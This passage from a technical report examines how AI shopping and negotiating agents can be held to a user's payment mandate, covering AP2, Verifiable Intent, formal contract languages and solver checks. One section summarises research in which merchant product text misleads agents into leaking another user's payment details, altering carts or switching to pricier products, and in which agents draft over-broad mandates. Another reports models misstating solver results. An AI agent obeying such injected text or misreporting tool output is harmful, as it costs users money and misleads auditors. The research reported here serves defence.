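| Arbitration only with the user's consent | None | No check |

An amount range with a maximum of €40 enforces the limit on each bill, so it blocks the offer whose first bill is €77. The user could raise the maximum to €80 to let the fee through, but then the agent could also agree to €80 a month, and the budget would last only six months.

The constraints apply when a payment is made, which may be long after the contract binds the user. If the agent accepts the offer of three months at €29 and nine at €42, and makes each monthly payment under the mandate, the first three payments pass and the fourth fails, but the user is already bound by the contract. A 24-month contract at €38 a month is worse. The first twelve payments, €456 in total, pass every check. The mandate then blocks the thirteenth, with another €456 still due to the supplier.

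Both contracts are examples of an authority gap, the set of actions that a signed authorisation makes possible but the mandate does not permit. Here the user's full mandate has four hard limits, and the signed AP2 documents enforce only some of them. Signatures for blockchain payments can leave a similar gap.

The list of permitted items does not constrain the terms of a negotiated contract. Each item needs an identifier, and a contract with bespoke terms has none until the agents finish negotiating. The user could list the supplier's standard package, but the same identifier would fit a version that allows data sales and one that forbids them. The sample checkout in AP2's documentation, for a pair of trainers, includes a 30-day return policy and standard shipping, and neither of the standard checkout constraints applies to those terms.

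AP2 thus treats goods and contract terms differently. An item that the user did not list makes the check fail, but an extra clause passes unless a constraint covers it. A missing constraint also widens the agent's authority. For example, without a list of payees, the agent may pay anyone.

Amounts can be ambiguous. AP2 defines the maximum of an amount range as a whole number of cents, yet one of its examples gives it as 100.50. AP2 does not specify a unit for the budget, and its example uses 1000.00. So one program could read a budget of 48000 as €480 and another as €48,000.

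### Adding a constraint for contract terms

Developers can add constraint types to AP2. Each new type needs a unique name, a list of its fields (including which ones the agent may keep hidden) and a rule for evaluating it. A constraint on the minimum term could have this definition:

- **Name:** com.example.broadband.minimum_term
- **Field:** max_months, a whole number that the agent must reveal
- **Rule:** the signed checkout must contain a minimum term in months, and that number must not exceed max_months. If the checkout contains no minimum term, the check fails.

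A ban on data sales could work the same way, with a yes-or-no field. In both cases, the supplier has to include the field in its signed checkout and run the new rule. Under AP2's rules, a supplier that does not recognise the constraint type must treat the check as failed. It returns an error, and the agent may then ask the user to approve the finished contract directly. This is safe, but it removes the benefit of delegation until suppliers adopt the same types.

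Some new constraints would also reveal more to the supplier. Under AP2, the merchant, here the supplier, would have to check the price schedule in the checkout to make sure that no later monthly price exceeds €40, so it would see the user's limit. It would see the limit only after signing the offer, too late to raise the price of this contract, but it could use the limit to set a higher price for the next one.

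### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent and EU wallets

Mastercard developed a related format with Google. Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, announced it in March as a tamper-resistant record of what a user authorised. The draft specification, Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), builds that record in three layers:

| Layer | Who signs it | Content when the user is away | Lifetime |
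|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credential provider | The user's identity and card reference | About a year |
| 2 | User's device | Limits on the purchase and the agent's key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3 | Agent | Final purchase and payment | About five minutes |

If the user is present, they sign the final purchase in layer 2, and layer 3 is unnecessary. Layer 2 then lasts about 15 minutes. The short lifetimes reduce the harm from a stolen or forgotten authorisation. AP2 sets no fixed period for its open mandates, but recommends the shortest one that lets the agent finish its task. The sample mandates in its documentation last one hour. Monthly payments are awkward under either approach because a 12-month broadband contract, for example, needs either a year-long authorisation or a new one at intervals.

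Verifiable Intent distinguishes limits that a program enforces, such as amount, payee and merchant, from descriptive fields such as brand, colour and size. The user signs both. But if the broadband user's ban on data sales appeared only in a descriptive field, no program would stop a contract that broke it, though an auditor could later use the field as evidence of what the user wanted.

The two formats have much the same vocabulary. *Verifiable Intent* (Borthwick and Msebenzi, 2026) lists constraints for permitted merchants and items, payees, amount ranges, budgets, recurrence and the link between payment and purchase. It has none for a minimum term or data use. As in AP2, a checker must reject a mandate that contains an unknown constraint type.

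Borthwick and Msebenzi propose adding constraints based on facts that neither side controls, such as whether a stock market is open or a wallet holds enough money. An outside body would sign a statement of each fact, and the checker would verify it before the purchase. Their proposal is an individual draft and has not been adopted as a standard. EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, has separately proposed a layer for recording intent, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments*.

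Under the EU's 2024 regulation on digital identity, digital identity wallets can hold electronic attestations of a person's attributes, including powers to represent another person or a company. Such an attestation could show that an employee may sign for an employer. That would help with business purchases, because a valid signature on an AP2 mandate does not by itself show that the employee had the power to commit the company. The company would still need a mandate, because the attestation would not contain the limits for a particular purchase. AP2's glossary mentions electronic attestations only as a form of payment credential, which identifies the card or account to charge.

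### Valid signatures on mandates the user did not intend

AP2's checks compare a purchase with the open mandate, but they cannot show that the open mandate was right. The agent writes the first draft of that mandate, and AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker.

Aviv and colleagues examined this weakness in version 0.2. They catalogued 48 threats across five ways of deploying the protocol and rated eight as high risk in at least one of them. No complete public deployment existed, so they built a test system and demonstrated attacks that covered all eight. The mandates could have valid signatures even though the purchase no longer matched what the user wanted, so the attacks did not require breaking the cryptography.

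In one demonstration, a user asked for a camera that cost no more than $50. The open mandate the user approved allowed a payment of up to $80 to any payee, and the merchant charged $80. The purchase was within the mandate but exceeded the limit the user had asked for. The approval screen had shown the $80 limit but described it as a routine margin for the checkout. The catalogue also includes mandates that are too broad because the agent filled in missing limits without asking, and approval screens whose summaries differ from the fields the user signs.

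Aviv and colleagues propose several defences:

- Fixed rules outside the language model should decide when the agent must go back to the user.
- Text from a merchant may state a price or fee, but must never justify a higher ceiling or the removal of a restriction.
- The trusted surface should show the exact maximum and point out when the mandate has no restriction on payees.
- It should reject a maximum above the user's limit, and sign only what it has displayed.

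The trusted surface can reject a maximum that is too high only if it has a copy of the user's limit that the agent could not have altered. The broadband user could type the monthly price, total and minimum term directly into a short form there. The screen could then display "€40 per payment, €480 in total, no limit on the length of the contract", which would show the user that a constraint is missing. This depends on the user reading the screen, but a few lines are easier to read than a contract.

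The researchers also built a scanner that looks for these weaknesses in a company's software. It found 14 of 18 threats planted in their own test system. It caught all nine that involved problems such as confused roles, reused mandates and data leaking through shared systems, but only five of the nine in which the meaning of a mandate or transaction could differ from what the user intended. With so few cases, this is only weak evidence that the second kind is harder for software to find.

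Some developers may also leave the limits out. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) found that one of the two sample shopping agents published with AP2 v0.2 sets no constraints, and that checking a purchase against an empty list of constraints finds no violations. That agent is for purchases where the user is present and confirms the cart, so the user has to notice any problem. The other sample agent, for purchases made while the user is absent, sets a payee list and an amount range.

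Louck and colleagues also tested whether merchants' product text could mislead shopping agents. Agents running on the Gemini models that AP2's samples use by default retrieved another user's payment details in 90% of trials, built a cart that differed from what the user had seen in 56%, and switched from a cheaper product to a more expensive one in 73.3%.

Their defence treats the signed request as a limited grant of authority. It ties each lookup of payment details to the session that asked for it, and compares each item in the cart with the listing the user saw. These checks blocked the wrong payment details and the altered carts without stopping any legitimate purchases. They cannot detect a switch to a more expensive product, because the cart still matches the listing. To cover that case, the defence asks the user to confirm any spending that the request did not authorise. Stating a budget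 in the request avoids unnecessary confirmations, but it does not show which of two affordable products the user wanted.

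## Turning negotiated wording into terms a program can check

Agents usually negotiate a contract in prose, so somebody has to put its terms into the same fields as the mandate before a program can compare the two. A mistake at this step spoils every later check, because the program then tests a contract the parties did not make.

### Why a program cannot test the prose directly

Suppose the supplier's draft reads, "The monthly charge is €34 and may change in line with our published tariff." A program that looks for amounts in euros finds 34 and approves the price. But the most the user could owe depends on the tariff, a separate document that the supplier controls. A language model would probably detect this, but its interpretation can vary between runs, and text hidden in the draft can influence it.

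Prose also relies on unstated assumptions. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) studied clauses from real non-disclosure agreements. One clause covered all information disclosed or recorded in any form. Most readers would conclude that it can cover spoken information, but in strict logic that follows only with the added premise that speech is a form of disclosure. The researchers relabelled 400 examples from an existing dataset by this standard. In 89 of them, the original label treated the question as settled when the text alone did not settle it.

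### Fixed fields, reviewed clauses or free prose

The agents can avoid prose by negotiating over a schema, a fixed list of fields with a type and permitted values for each. They exchange only values, such as a price of €34 and a term of 12 months. Nobody has to translate the result, and a program can check the whole contract space C in advance. Somebody still has to define what each field means, such as whether the monthly price includes tax, but only once for all contracts.

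The agents can't agree on anything the schema has no field for. For example, a user who may move house in the spring might want to leave without charge if the supplier doesn't serve the new address. Sajja and Zimmermann point out that most research on automated negotiation uses a fixed set of issues, which leaves out conditional clauses like this.

A clause library allows more variety. Lawyers write each clause once, with blanks for the values, and pair it with a formal rule. The agents choose clauses and fill in the blanks. *A Web-Based Environment for the Specification and Generation of Smart Legal Contracts* (Meloche, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) presents tools of this kind built around Symboleo, a formal language for contracts. In its example, a household sells electricity to a buyer. A person translates the contract template into Symboleo by hand. The contract's author can then add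 a time limit to the delivery clause, such as "before March 31, 2024" or "within 2 weeks of Buyer paying Prosumer", and the software translates the addition. This works because the software accepts only a controlled language, a restricted form of English that it can convert.

The software generated about 618 lines of code from the formal contract, which had about 41 lines. Adding one or two time limits changed between 2.1% and 8.1% of that code, and a programmer making those changes by hand could easily miss one. But a lawyer still has to write any clause that the library lacks, and clauses that are sound on their own can contradict each other when combined.

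When agents negotiate freely and their agreement is translated afterwards, they can agree to any terms. Sajja and Zimmermann took this approach with their catering contracts, treating each one as a function that takes a complete history of payments and deliveries and returns 1 if the parties kept the contract and 0 if they did not. Such a function can represent a clause like "if a delivery is short, the next payment falls". It also exposes gaps in some contracts, which are impossible to keep in certain situations. However, every new contract needs its own translation, which may be wrong.

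A broadband contract could combine the methods. Price, fees, length and data use would go into fields, while renewal and arbitration terms would come from a clause library. The agents could write the rest freely, as long as the free text never changes a field.

### From a renewal clause to a rule

Take the offer of €32 for six months, then €38, with a €45 fee, and suppose it contains this clause:

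*The contract renews for 12 months at the last monthly price unless the customer gives notice at least 30 days before the end date. The supplier must send a reminder between 60 and 40 days before the end date. If it does not, the customer may end the renewed contract at any time without charge.*

If the end date is 31 January 2028, the clause breaks down as follows:

| Part | Content | Date or amount |
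|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The contract is still running 60 days before its end | 2 December 2027 |
| Supplier's duty and deadline | Send a reminder | By 22 December 2027 |
| Customer's deadline | Give notice to stop the renewal | By 1 January 2028 |
| Consequence of no notice | 12 more months at €38 | €456 |
| Consequence of no reminder | Customer may leave without charge | Any time after renewal |

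A schema with a field for the minimum term but none for renewal would record 12 months, and this contract would pass the check. A user who forgot to give notice would then owe €921 (€465 + €456). The translator also has to make choices that the clause leaves open. For example, a letter posted on 1 January and delivered on 3 January is in time only if notice counts from the day of posting.

An obligation in Symboleo has four slots: who owes the duty, to whom, under what condition, and what must happen. In slightly simplified notation, the supplier's duty becomes

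O(supplier, customer, contract running, reminder sent between 2 and 22 December 2027).

Symboleo also has powers, which let a party change the contract itself, for example by suspending or ending it. One side's breach can give the other side a power. Here, a missed reminder gives the customer the power to end the renewed contract.

The O comes from deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. If O(p) means that p is obligatory, then p is forbidden when O(not p) is true, and permitted when it is not forbidden. Ordinary logic handles breaches badly. If a program stores "the supplier sends a reminder" as a plain fact and then records that the supplier sent none, the two facts contradict each other. In deontic logic, "the supplier ought to send a reminder" and "the supplier did not send one" can both be true, and together they describe a breach. Deontic logic usually defines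 p as obligatory if p is true in every possible situation where everyone does what they should. *Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026) extends this approach to actions that create obligations, with legal documents as one of its intended uses.

Stipula, another contract language, represents a contract as a set of states. *Formal Verification of Legal Contracts* (2025) explains that a party may take an action only in the states that allow it, and that timed events enforce deadlines. The broadband contract could have the states "running", "notice given", "renewed" and "ended". The customer can give notice only while the contract is running, and an event on the end date moves a running contract to "renewed".

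A program can search terms in this form for clauses that can never apply, a problem that *Decidability Problems for Micro-Stipula* (2025) examines. Suppose a draft contained two sentences that look harmless when read separately: one lets the customer give notice only after receiving the reminder, and the other schedules the reminder for 20 days before the end. The customer could never stop the renewal, because the deadline for notice would have passed ten days before the reminder.

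### How accurately models extract and translate clauses

*A Few Good Clauses* (Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five leading commercial models could fill in 26 fields from 24 long contracts in US company filings. At least two lawyers had labelled each contract. The models were scored on F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's answers that were right) with recall (the share of the labelled terms that it found). A perfect score is 1.

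| Field | Lowest and highest F1 of the five models |
|---|---|
| Parties | 0.97–0.98 |
| Governing law | 0.92–0.98 |
| Renewal notice period | 0.75–1.00 |
| Length of contract | 0.73–0.93 |
| Type of renewal | 0.65–0.87 |
| Dispute resolution | 0.60–0.77 |
| Total contract value | 0.60–0.70 |
| Length of renewal | 0.57–0.67 |
| Annual contract value | 0.25–0.48 |

The models extracted names well but did badly on money, and money matters most for the broadband user's limits. Some of the errors probably come from the scoring, which did not convert dates or currencies to a common format. Several fields appeared in only a few of the contracts. The researchers work for Onit, whose own extraction model scored slightly higher overall (0.84) than the others (0.78 to 0.82). Newer models, such as Claude Opus 5, which Sajja and Zimmermann tested in August, may do better.

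Models also return terms that are not in the contract. GPT-5.4 found 90% of the labelled terms, but 31% of its answers did not match any label. Tekin (2026), in *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, measured this more directly with RoBERTa, a much older model, on 102 contracts. When a contract had no clause of the requested type, the model returned one anyway 45.4% of the time. Tekin had set it to find as many real clauses as possible, which increases such false alarms. It makes sense to accept more false alarms than an ordinary accuracy score would favour, because a user can check a false alarm about arbitration in a moment, while a missed arbitration clause could be binding.

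Translating a clause into logic is harder than finding it. Wang and colleagues gave five models a contract clause and a statement about it, and asked them to write both as logical formulas. A solver, a program that decides what follows from formulas, then determined whether the clause implied the statement, contradicted it or did neither. The solver's answer was right 74.5% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6's translations, and between 42% and 60% of the time with the other four models'. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 48%.

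The models often added assumptions that were not in the text. For example, one model encoded a clause about returning materials on request with extra rules about permissions and about duties that outlast the contract. Some of the code also failed to run. Claude had the fewest such failures, but its code still had errors in about a quarter of cases.

When Claude stated the answer itself, its accuracy rose to 83.0%. But all five models sometimes reported a solver answer that differed from the one the solver gave when the researchers ran it. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B. An auditor therefore needs output from a solver run outside the model.

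Code that runs may still encode the wrong rule, a problem that *Law And Order* (2026) raises for tax law. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a very small test in which three of four accepted translations contained errors of meaning that produced no warning.

### Forty clauses at 98%

Even a good translator is likely to make a mistake somewhere in a long contract. If each clause has a 98% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all 40 clauses are right is

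0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45.

About 55 of every 100 such contracts would contain at least one mistranslated clause. To translate all 40 clauses correctly in 95% of contracts, the translator would need to be about 99.87% accurate on each clause.

Errors may not be independent. A translator who misreads the definition of "charges" may get every clause that uses the word wrong, so the errors cluster in fewer contracts. If we don't know how the errors are related, 98% accuracy per clause could mean that anywhere from 20% to 98% of contracts are entirely right.

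Only some errors affect the mandate. If six of the 40 clauses concern the user's limits, the chance that all six are right is about 89%. But someone first has to identify those six, and a relevant one, such as a sentence about the published tariff, may appear under "General provisions".

### Comparing translations and asking a person

A second translation can expose errors in the first, but the benefit depends heavily on how different the translators are. If the second translation exposes nine errors in ten and a person corrects them, accuracy per clause rises from 98% to 99.8%, and all 40 clauses are right about 92% of the time. If the second translator repeats half of the first translator's mistakes, accuracy per clause rises only to 99%, and all 40 clauses are right about 67% of the time.

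In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine models each turn ten provisions of EU law into a tree of yes-or-no conditions. Their software compared the trees in pairs and searched for combinations of facts on which two trees gave different results. Roughly half of the 304 pairs with enough in common to compare disagreed on at least one case. One of the nine models, Claude Opus 4.6, then wrote up selected disagreements as short stories for a lawyer to judge.

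One story concerned a gym contract that capped the gym's liability for injuries at €500. To decide whether the term was unfair, the models had to determine whether the parties had negotiated it individually. Kimi K2.5 required two conditions for a term to count as not negotiated, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1 correctly required only one of them. But Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1 made the same mistake about another part of the rule, so comparing their trees could not reveal it.

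For the broadband contract, a story might describe a customer who posts a letter on 1 January that arrives on the 3rd. The user or a lawyer can say, without reading any logic, whether the contract renews.

Another way to test a formula is to translate it back into prose. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) had a model turn a legal rule into logic, describe the result in English, and turn that description into logic again. A solver then checked whether the two formulas were equivalent. They tested 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. Between 45% and 67% passed at first, depending on the model and the field of law, and between 79% and 86% passed after up to three rounds of repair. With GPT-5.2 translating and Claude Opus 4.6 locating the errors, 91% of the traffic rules and 95% of the wildlife rules passed.

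These figures measure consistency, not accuracy. If the first translation drops a condition, the English description lacks it too, so the second formula still matches the first. A separate language test suggested a change of meaning in about 16% of the rules that passed.

The rules that resisted repair had recognisable features:

- The vocabulary had no term for something in the rule.
- Conditions joined by "and" and "or" sat inside one another.
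- An exception suspended a duty, and the English description turned it into a positive statement.
- A numerical threshold depended on another value.

The renewal clause has an exception ("unless the customer gives notice"), so it is the kind of clause to check by hand. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which has several models revise their translations until they converge, also found that missing vocabulary was the main obstacle to translating driving law. A well-designed schema therefore helps even when agents negotiate freely, because it gives the translator terms to translate into.

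*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two precautions that would help here. The translator numbers every requirement in the text and links each formal rule to a number, so a requirement without a rule is easy to spot. The model that turns the rules back into prose doesn't see the original text, so it can't use it to fill gaps in the rules.

Human review works best on the clauses where these tests disagree. Wang and colleagues propose using a solver to find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would settle a question, then asking a lawyer to accept or reject only those assumptions. They have not yet tested this with lawyers. People also disagree with each other, and the study's two annotators, who had training in formal reasoning, gave the same label in 81% of cases.

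### When the prose and the data disagree

If an agreement exists both as prose and as data, the parties need a term specifying which version prevails. Suppose the data gives a price of €34 for all 12 months, while the prose allows the price to change in line with the tariff. A program can check the price in the data, but the supplier is bound to that price for all 12 months only if the data prevails.

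The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, concludes in *Smart contracts* that existing law can accommodate smart legal contracts. These can consist of prose that code carries out, code alone, or a mixture (Oxford Law Blogs, 2021). The Commission lists points for the parties to settle, including whether the code defines the obligations or only performs them, and whether the prose or the code takes precedence if they conflict (summarised in DLA Piper, 2022).

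When a program checks an agreement against a mandate, the safest rule is that the data prevails over the prose on every field the program tested, and the prose prevails on everything else. An error in translating the prose into data can then make the contract differ from what the agents discussed, but it cannot take the tested terms outside the mandate. The rule must also cover documents that the prose refers to, such as the tariff.

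Data can be ambiguous too. The AP2 budget of 48000 could mean €480 or €48,000, and stating the unit in the schema is easier than having a court decide. According to Legal Futures' *Smart contracts*, the Law Commission would want the court to ask what the code means to a "reasonable coder", a reasonable person who understands code. Slaughter and May adds that expert coders could help the court much as a translator does with a foreign-language contract.

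Companies that trade regularly can decide whether prose or data prevails in a conflict by including a term in a framework agreement, which people sign before their agents start making individual deals. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides model terms for such agreements, including one that requires each company to set its system's parameters to match the agreement. The May 2026 draft has no term on conflicts between prose and data, so companies that use it would have to add one.

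### "Reasonable notice"

Some terms have no exact translation. If the supplier may raise the price "after reasonable notice", a program can't calculate how many days that means. The agents can replace the phrase with a number, such as 30 days, which makes the term checkable but less flexible. Thirty days may be plenty for a small rise but too short for one that forces the user to find another supplier.

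Agents can also keep a vague phrase and add a limit, as in "reasonable notice, and never less than 30 days". A program can then confirm that the user gets at least 30 days, and any dispute about what is reasonable can only lengthen the period. For a "reasonable fee", the limit has to be a maximum.

When a term such as "service of reasonable quality" can't be reduced to a number, the parties can name an evaluator in advance. Ciliberto and colleagues provide for an appointed expert to do this. The contract should state who decides, on what evidence, by what date, and what happens if no decision arrives. A program can then check that the named evaluator signed a decision in time, but not whether the decision was sensible. An expert's fee could easily exceed the amount at stake in a €465 broadband contract. A language model would be cheaper, but the contract would have to specify its exact version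 and instructions, and both sides would have to accept that it can misread the evidence.

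## Testing an agreement against the limits before it binds

Once the terms are in fields, a program can test the finished agreement c just before the agent accepts it, but this check has to run for every deal. The program can instead test the supplier's whole template, and with it the contract space C, before the agents start talking. That check runs once and covers every contract the agents later make with the template.

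### Checking one finished agreement

If all prices are fixed, the program only has to add up prices and fees and compare the results with the limits. If the supplier may raise the price later, the program has to use the largest rise the contract allows, because the supplier chooses the actual rise after the user is bound.

The program must take its values from the text the agent is about to accept. If it relies on the agent's summary, an agent that misreads €48 as €38 will get a bad contract approved. Comparing hashes of the checked and accepted texts shows whether they are the same. If either side changes a word after the check, the program has to run again.

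Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells this type of check for AI agents. Its *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a gateway that sits between an agent and its tools and blocks every action unless a written rule permits it. The rules are in Cedar, a language AWS designed for permissions. The gateway runs outside the language model, so hidden instructions that mislead the model don't change the rules.

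A small error in a rule can change which agreements it permits. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a refund limit of "$500 or less", but the rule it shows permits only amounts below $500. The same error in the broadband mandate would rule out twelve months at €40 with no fee, which the user allows.

These checks are fast. In two sample applications, *Cedar* (2024) measured median times of 4 to 11 microseconds to decide a request.

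### Searching a contract space for a breach

A constraint solver can check a template without testing its contracts one by one. It is a program that takes conditions with unknown values in them, and either finds values that satisfy all the conditions or proves that no such values exist. To test a template, someone gives the solver two conditions:

- the contract follows the template, and
- the contract breaks at least one limit in the mandate.

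If the solver finds a contract that meets both conditions, it returns that contract as a counterexample, with the exact price, fee and term. If it proves that none exists, every contract in C is within M.

AWS has long used this method to compare sets of access rules. In *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, Backes, Bolignano and colleagues give the example of a university course. One set lets students read the exam and teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. Another lets everyone read everything in the course folder, except that students may not read the answers. The solver proves that the second set permits everything the first does. The second set is more permissive, though. It also lets any stranger read the class roster, presumably because its author thought only about students.

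### Prices and fees in the broadband contract

Suppose the supplier's template has a 12-month term and no data sales. The monthly price is p for the first six months, the supplier may then raise it once by up to 3%, and there is a setup fee s. After the largest rise, the monthly price is 1.03p, so the user's €40 limit requires

1.03p ≤ 40, which gives p ≤ €38.83 (rounded down to the cent).

The total is six months at p, six months at 1.03p, and the fee:

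6p + 6 × 1.03p + s = 12.18p + s ≤ 480.

Now suppose the template limits each clause separately, with a price of up to €38.83 and a fee of up to €20. The solver searches for a permitted contract with 12.18p + s above 480 and finds one with a price of €38.83 and a fee of €20. Twelve months at that price cost €472.95 without a fee, which is below €480, but the fee raises the total to about €492.95. Less extreme combinations also fail, such as €38.50 with a €15 fee, which costs €483.93.

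At €38.83 a month, only about €7.05 remains for the fee. There are three ways to repair the template:

| Repair | Highest price | Highest fee | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the fee limit | €38.83 | €7.05 | €480.00 |
| Lower the price limit | €37.76 | €20 | €479.92 |
| Keep both limits and add the condition 12.18p + s ≤ 480 | €38.83 | €20 | €480.00 |

The added condition excludes the fewest acceptable contracts. It allows €38.50 with a €5 fee, which the lower price limit forbids, and €35 with a €20 fee, which the lower fee limit forbids.

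The proof that the first repair works is short enough to check by hand. Multiplying p ≤ 38.83 by 12.18 and adding s ≤ 7.05 gives 12.18p + s ≤ 479.9994, so no contract that meets both limits can cost more than €480. Some solvers can produce such a proof for much larger problems, so an auditor can check the result with a separate program instead of trusting the solver.

### A price rise without a cap

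If the template sets no maximum for the rise, negotiating a lower starting price cannot guarantee that the later price stays within €40. If the starting price is p and it rises by a fraction r, the price after month six is p(1 + r). This exceeds €40 whenever r is greater than 40/p − 1, and the contract allows the supplier to choose such an r for any p above zero. For example, a rise of 101% takes €20 a month to €40.20, and a rise of 4,000% takes €1 a month to €41.

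The solver's counterexample shows what the wording permits, so a 4,000% rise matters even if no supplier would try it. The same gap also permits a rise from €36 to €43, which is quite plausible. The agent should ask for a cap on price rises. At €35 a month with no fee, a cap of 14% is enough, since it keeps the price to at most €39.90 and the total to at most €449.40.

### What the absence of a counterexample proves

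A proof that no counterexample exists covers even contracts that nobody has thought of, which testing a sample cannot do. But the proof applies only to the formulas, so it doesn't protect the user if the formulas differ from the contract's wording. It also doesn't protect the user if the agents can leave the template, because a supplier's agent that can add a sentence of free text can write contracts outside the set the solver searched.

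A template can also pass because it allows nothing. If one clause requires a term of at most 12 months and another requires at least 24, no contract satisfies both, and the solver correctly finds no breach. AWS gives a similar example in which one rule permits refunds below $100 for gold customers and another forbids refunds below $500 for them. The second rule overrides the first, so the agent can never use the permission. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) treats such vacuity as a failure in its own right. The remedy is to have the solver first look for one contract that the template allows.

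*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) builds this precaution into a system in which a language model writes Cedar rules. The system first works out a "ceiling", the most the rules may allow, and "floors", which the rules must allow. In the broadband case, the mandate is the ceiling, and a floor could be an ordinary 12-month contract at €35 with no fee. A template that excludes that contract is too narrow to be useful.

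Their results also show that proven rules can still differ from what people want. In a test with 200 written requirements, the system returned rules for 197, all of which had passed every check against the ceilings and floors it had derived. Only 178 permitted exactly the same requests as the reference rules. The other 19 met ceilings and floors that were wrong or incomplete.

A proof also stops applying when the supplier edits the template. Small edits can have the opposite effect from the one a reader expects. In another AWS example, a bulk discount excludes limited-edition products, and someone limits the exclusion to orders of more than 200 units. The extra condition makes the rule look stricter, but an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets a discount that it would not have received under the old rule. A solver can find such differences by comparing the two versions.

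### Renewal, cancellation and missed payments

A contract's cost can depend on events after signing. To check such costs against the limits, a program needs a model of the contract's states and events, such as the one provided by a contract written in Stipula. One method gives the solver a separate copy of the state for each month and asks the solver to find a sequence of events that breaks a limit. *MANTRA* (2026) applies this technique to the steps that AI agents take with their tools, up to a fixed number.

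A search that finds no breach proves only that none occurs within the number of steps it covers. Suppose an offer costs €32 a month for six months and then €38 a month, with a €45 fee, and renews automatically. The user's limit is €480 for everything they could owe without agreeing to anything new. A search over 12 months finds a highest total of €465 and no breach, but a search over 13 months finds that the user could owe €503. The proof in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) likewise covers only sessions up to a chosen length, though within that length it makes the cautious assumption that the language model might output anything. A check on a contract should make the same assumption about the supplier.

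If the contract must end by a certain date, a search up to that date covers everything. A contract that can renew forever needs a proof by induction, which shows that the limit holds at the start and that if it holds one month, it also holds the next.

Cancellation can produce a breach in the middle of the contract. Suppose the same offer has no automatic renewal but charges a flat €100 if the user leaves early:

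| User leaves | Prices and setup fee | Cancellation charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After month 3 | €141 | €100 | €241 |
| After month 9 | €351 | €100 | €451 |
| After month 10 | €389 | €100 | €489 |
| After month 11 | €427 | €100 | €527 |
| At the end | €465 | none | €465 |

A person who tested only a very early cancellation and a full-length contract would miss the breach. However, the user can avoid the breach by staying for the last two months, which costs €76, less than the €100 charge. So the mandate has to state whether avoidable costs count towards the limit.

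If outcomes the user can avoid don't count as violations, the check has to treat the two sides differently. For every choice the supplier could make, the user must have at least one response that keeps the contract within the limits. An uncapped price rise could then pass if the user may leave free of charge before it takes effect. This protects only a user who notices the rise in time. Checking this condition is also usually harder for a solver than searching for one bad contract.

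Missed payments also need checking. If the supplier charges €10 for each reminder and may send any number of them, the total has no upper bound. A clause that makes all remaining payments due at once leaves the total unchanged, but a user who defaults after month seven gets a single bill for €190.

### Clauses that conflict only in combination

A contract can satisfy the user's limits and still not work because its clauses contradict each other. *Automated Consistency Analysis for Legal Contracts* (Khoja, Kölbl and colleagues, 2025) describes ContractCheck, a tool that looks for such conflicts in company sale contracts. People first rewrite the contract as standard blocks of text, each with a formal meaning. A solver then tests whether each obligation can be performed, and whether the parties can complete the contract as a whole.

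In one small example, the seller of a bakery promises that it can bake 10,000 pretzels a day. The sale closes on day 28. The buyer then has 14 days to report a shortfall, and the seller has 28 days after that to fix it. If the seller doesn't, it must pay compensation within another 14 days. Compensation may therefore fall due as late as day 84, but another clause ends all such claims on day 70. Each period is reasonable by itself, but together they mean that a buyer who waits for the repair can lose the right to compensation before it is due.

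The bakery contract also shows why it matters what the solver is asked to check. The seller promises to transfer the bakery, but a later clause makes a bank its owner, so the transfer is impossible. When the researchers checked only whether there was some way to complete the contract, the solver found one, because the buyer could pay on day 28 and withdraw on day 29. They found the problem when they tested the transfer separately. The solver also returned the two conflicting statements, which showed the researchers which clauses to change.

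In a realistic test, ContractCheck found all five errors planted in a German contract template of 21 pages and about 11,300 words. In one, a claim had to reach €20,000 before the seller paid anything, but another clause capped all compensation at 1% of the €1.8 million price, or €18,000, so the seller would never have to pay. ContractCheck ran 109 separate checks, the largest with 141 variables and 495 constraints, and none took the solver more than 30 milliseconds.

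So a solver can easily handle a long contract once it is in formal terms. The test is weaker evidence of how many real mistakes the tool would catch, because the researchers planted the errors themselves and translated the contract by hand. They also do not know what share of clauses in everyday contracts their blocks cover.

### Contracts that share a budget

A proof that one contract stays within the limits does not show that several contracts together do, so the check on a new contract also has to apply the mandate's cumulative budget. It should count each existing commitment at its highest possible cost. For example, a €6,000 supply contract that lets the supplier raise the price by 10% should count as €6,600.

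When a company has many agents, two that check the budget at the same time can overspend it together, even if each check is correct. Suppose €10,000 remains and two agents each negotiate a €6,000 order. Both check the budget at the same moment, see €10,000, and sign. The company now owes €12,000.

To prevent this, the system can reserve €6,000 before the first agent accepts, so the second agent sees only €4,000. The system must check the balance and reserve the money in a single step, then release the money if the talks fail. Alternatively, the company can give each agent €5,000 in advance. The agents then need no shared record, but neither can sign a €6,000 order, even if the other spends nothing.

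Contracts can also conflict over things other than money. For example, one contract may require the company to buy only from one supplier, while another commits it to buy from someone else. A program will find the conflict only if it checks the new contract together with those already in force.

### What makes a check slow or impossible

The difficulty of checking a contract depends more on the kind of conditions it contains than on its length. A problem is undecidable if no program can give a correct answer in every case, however long it runs.

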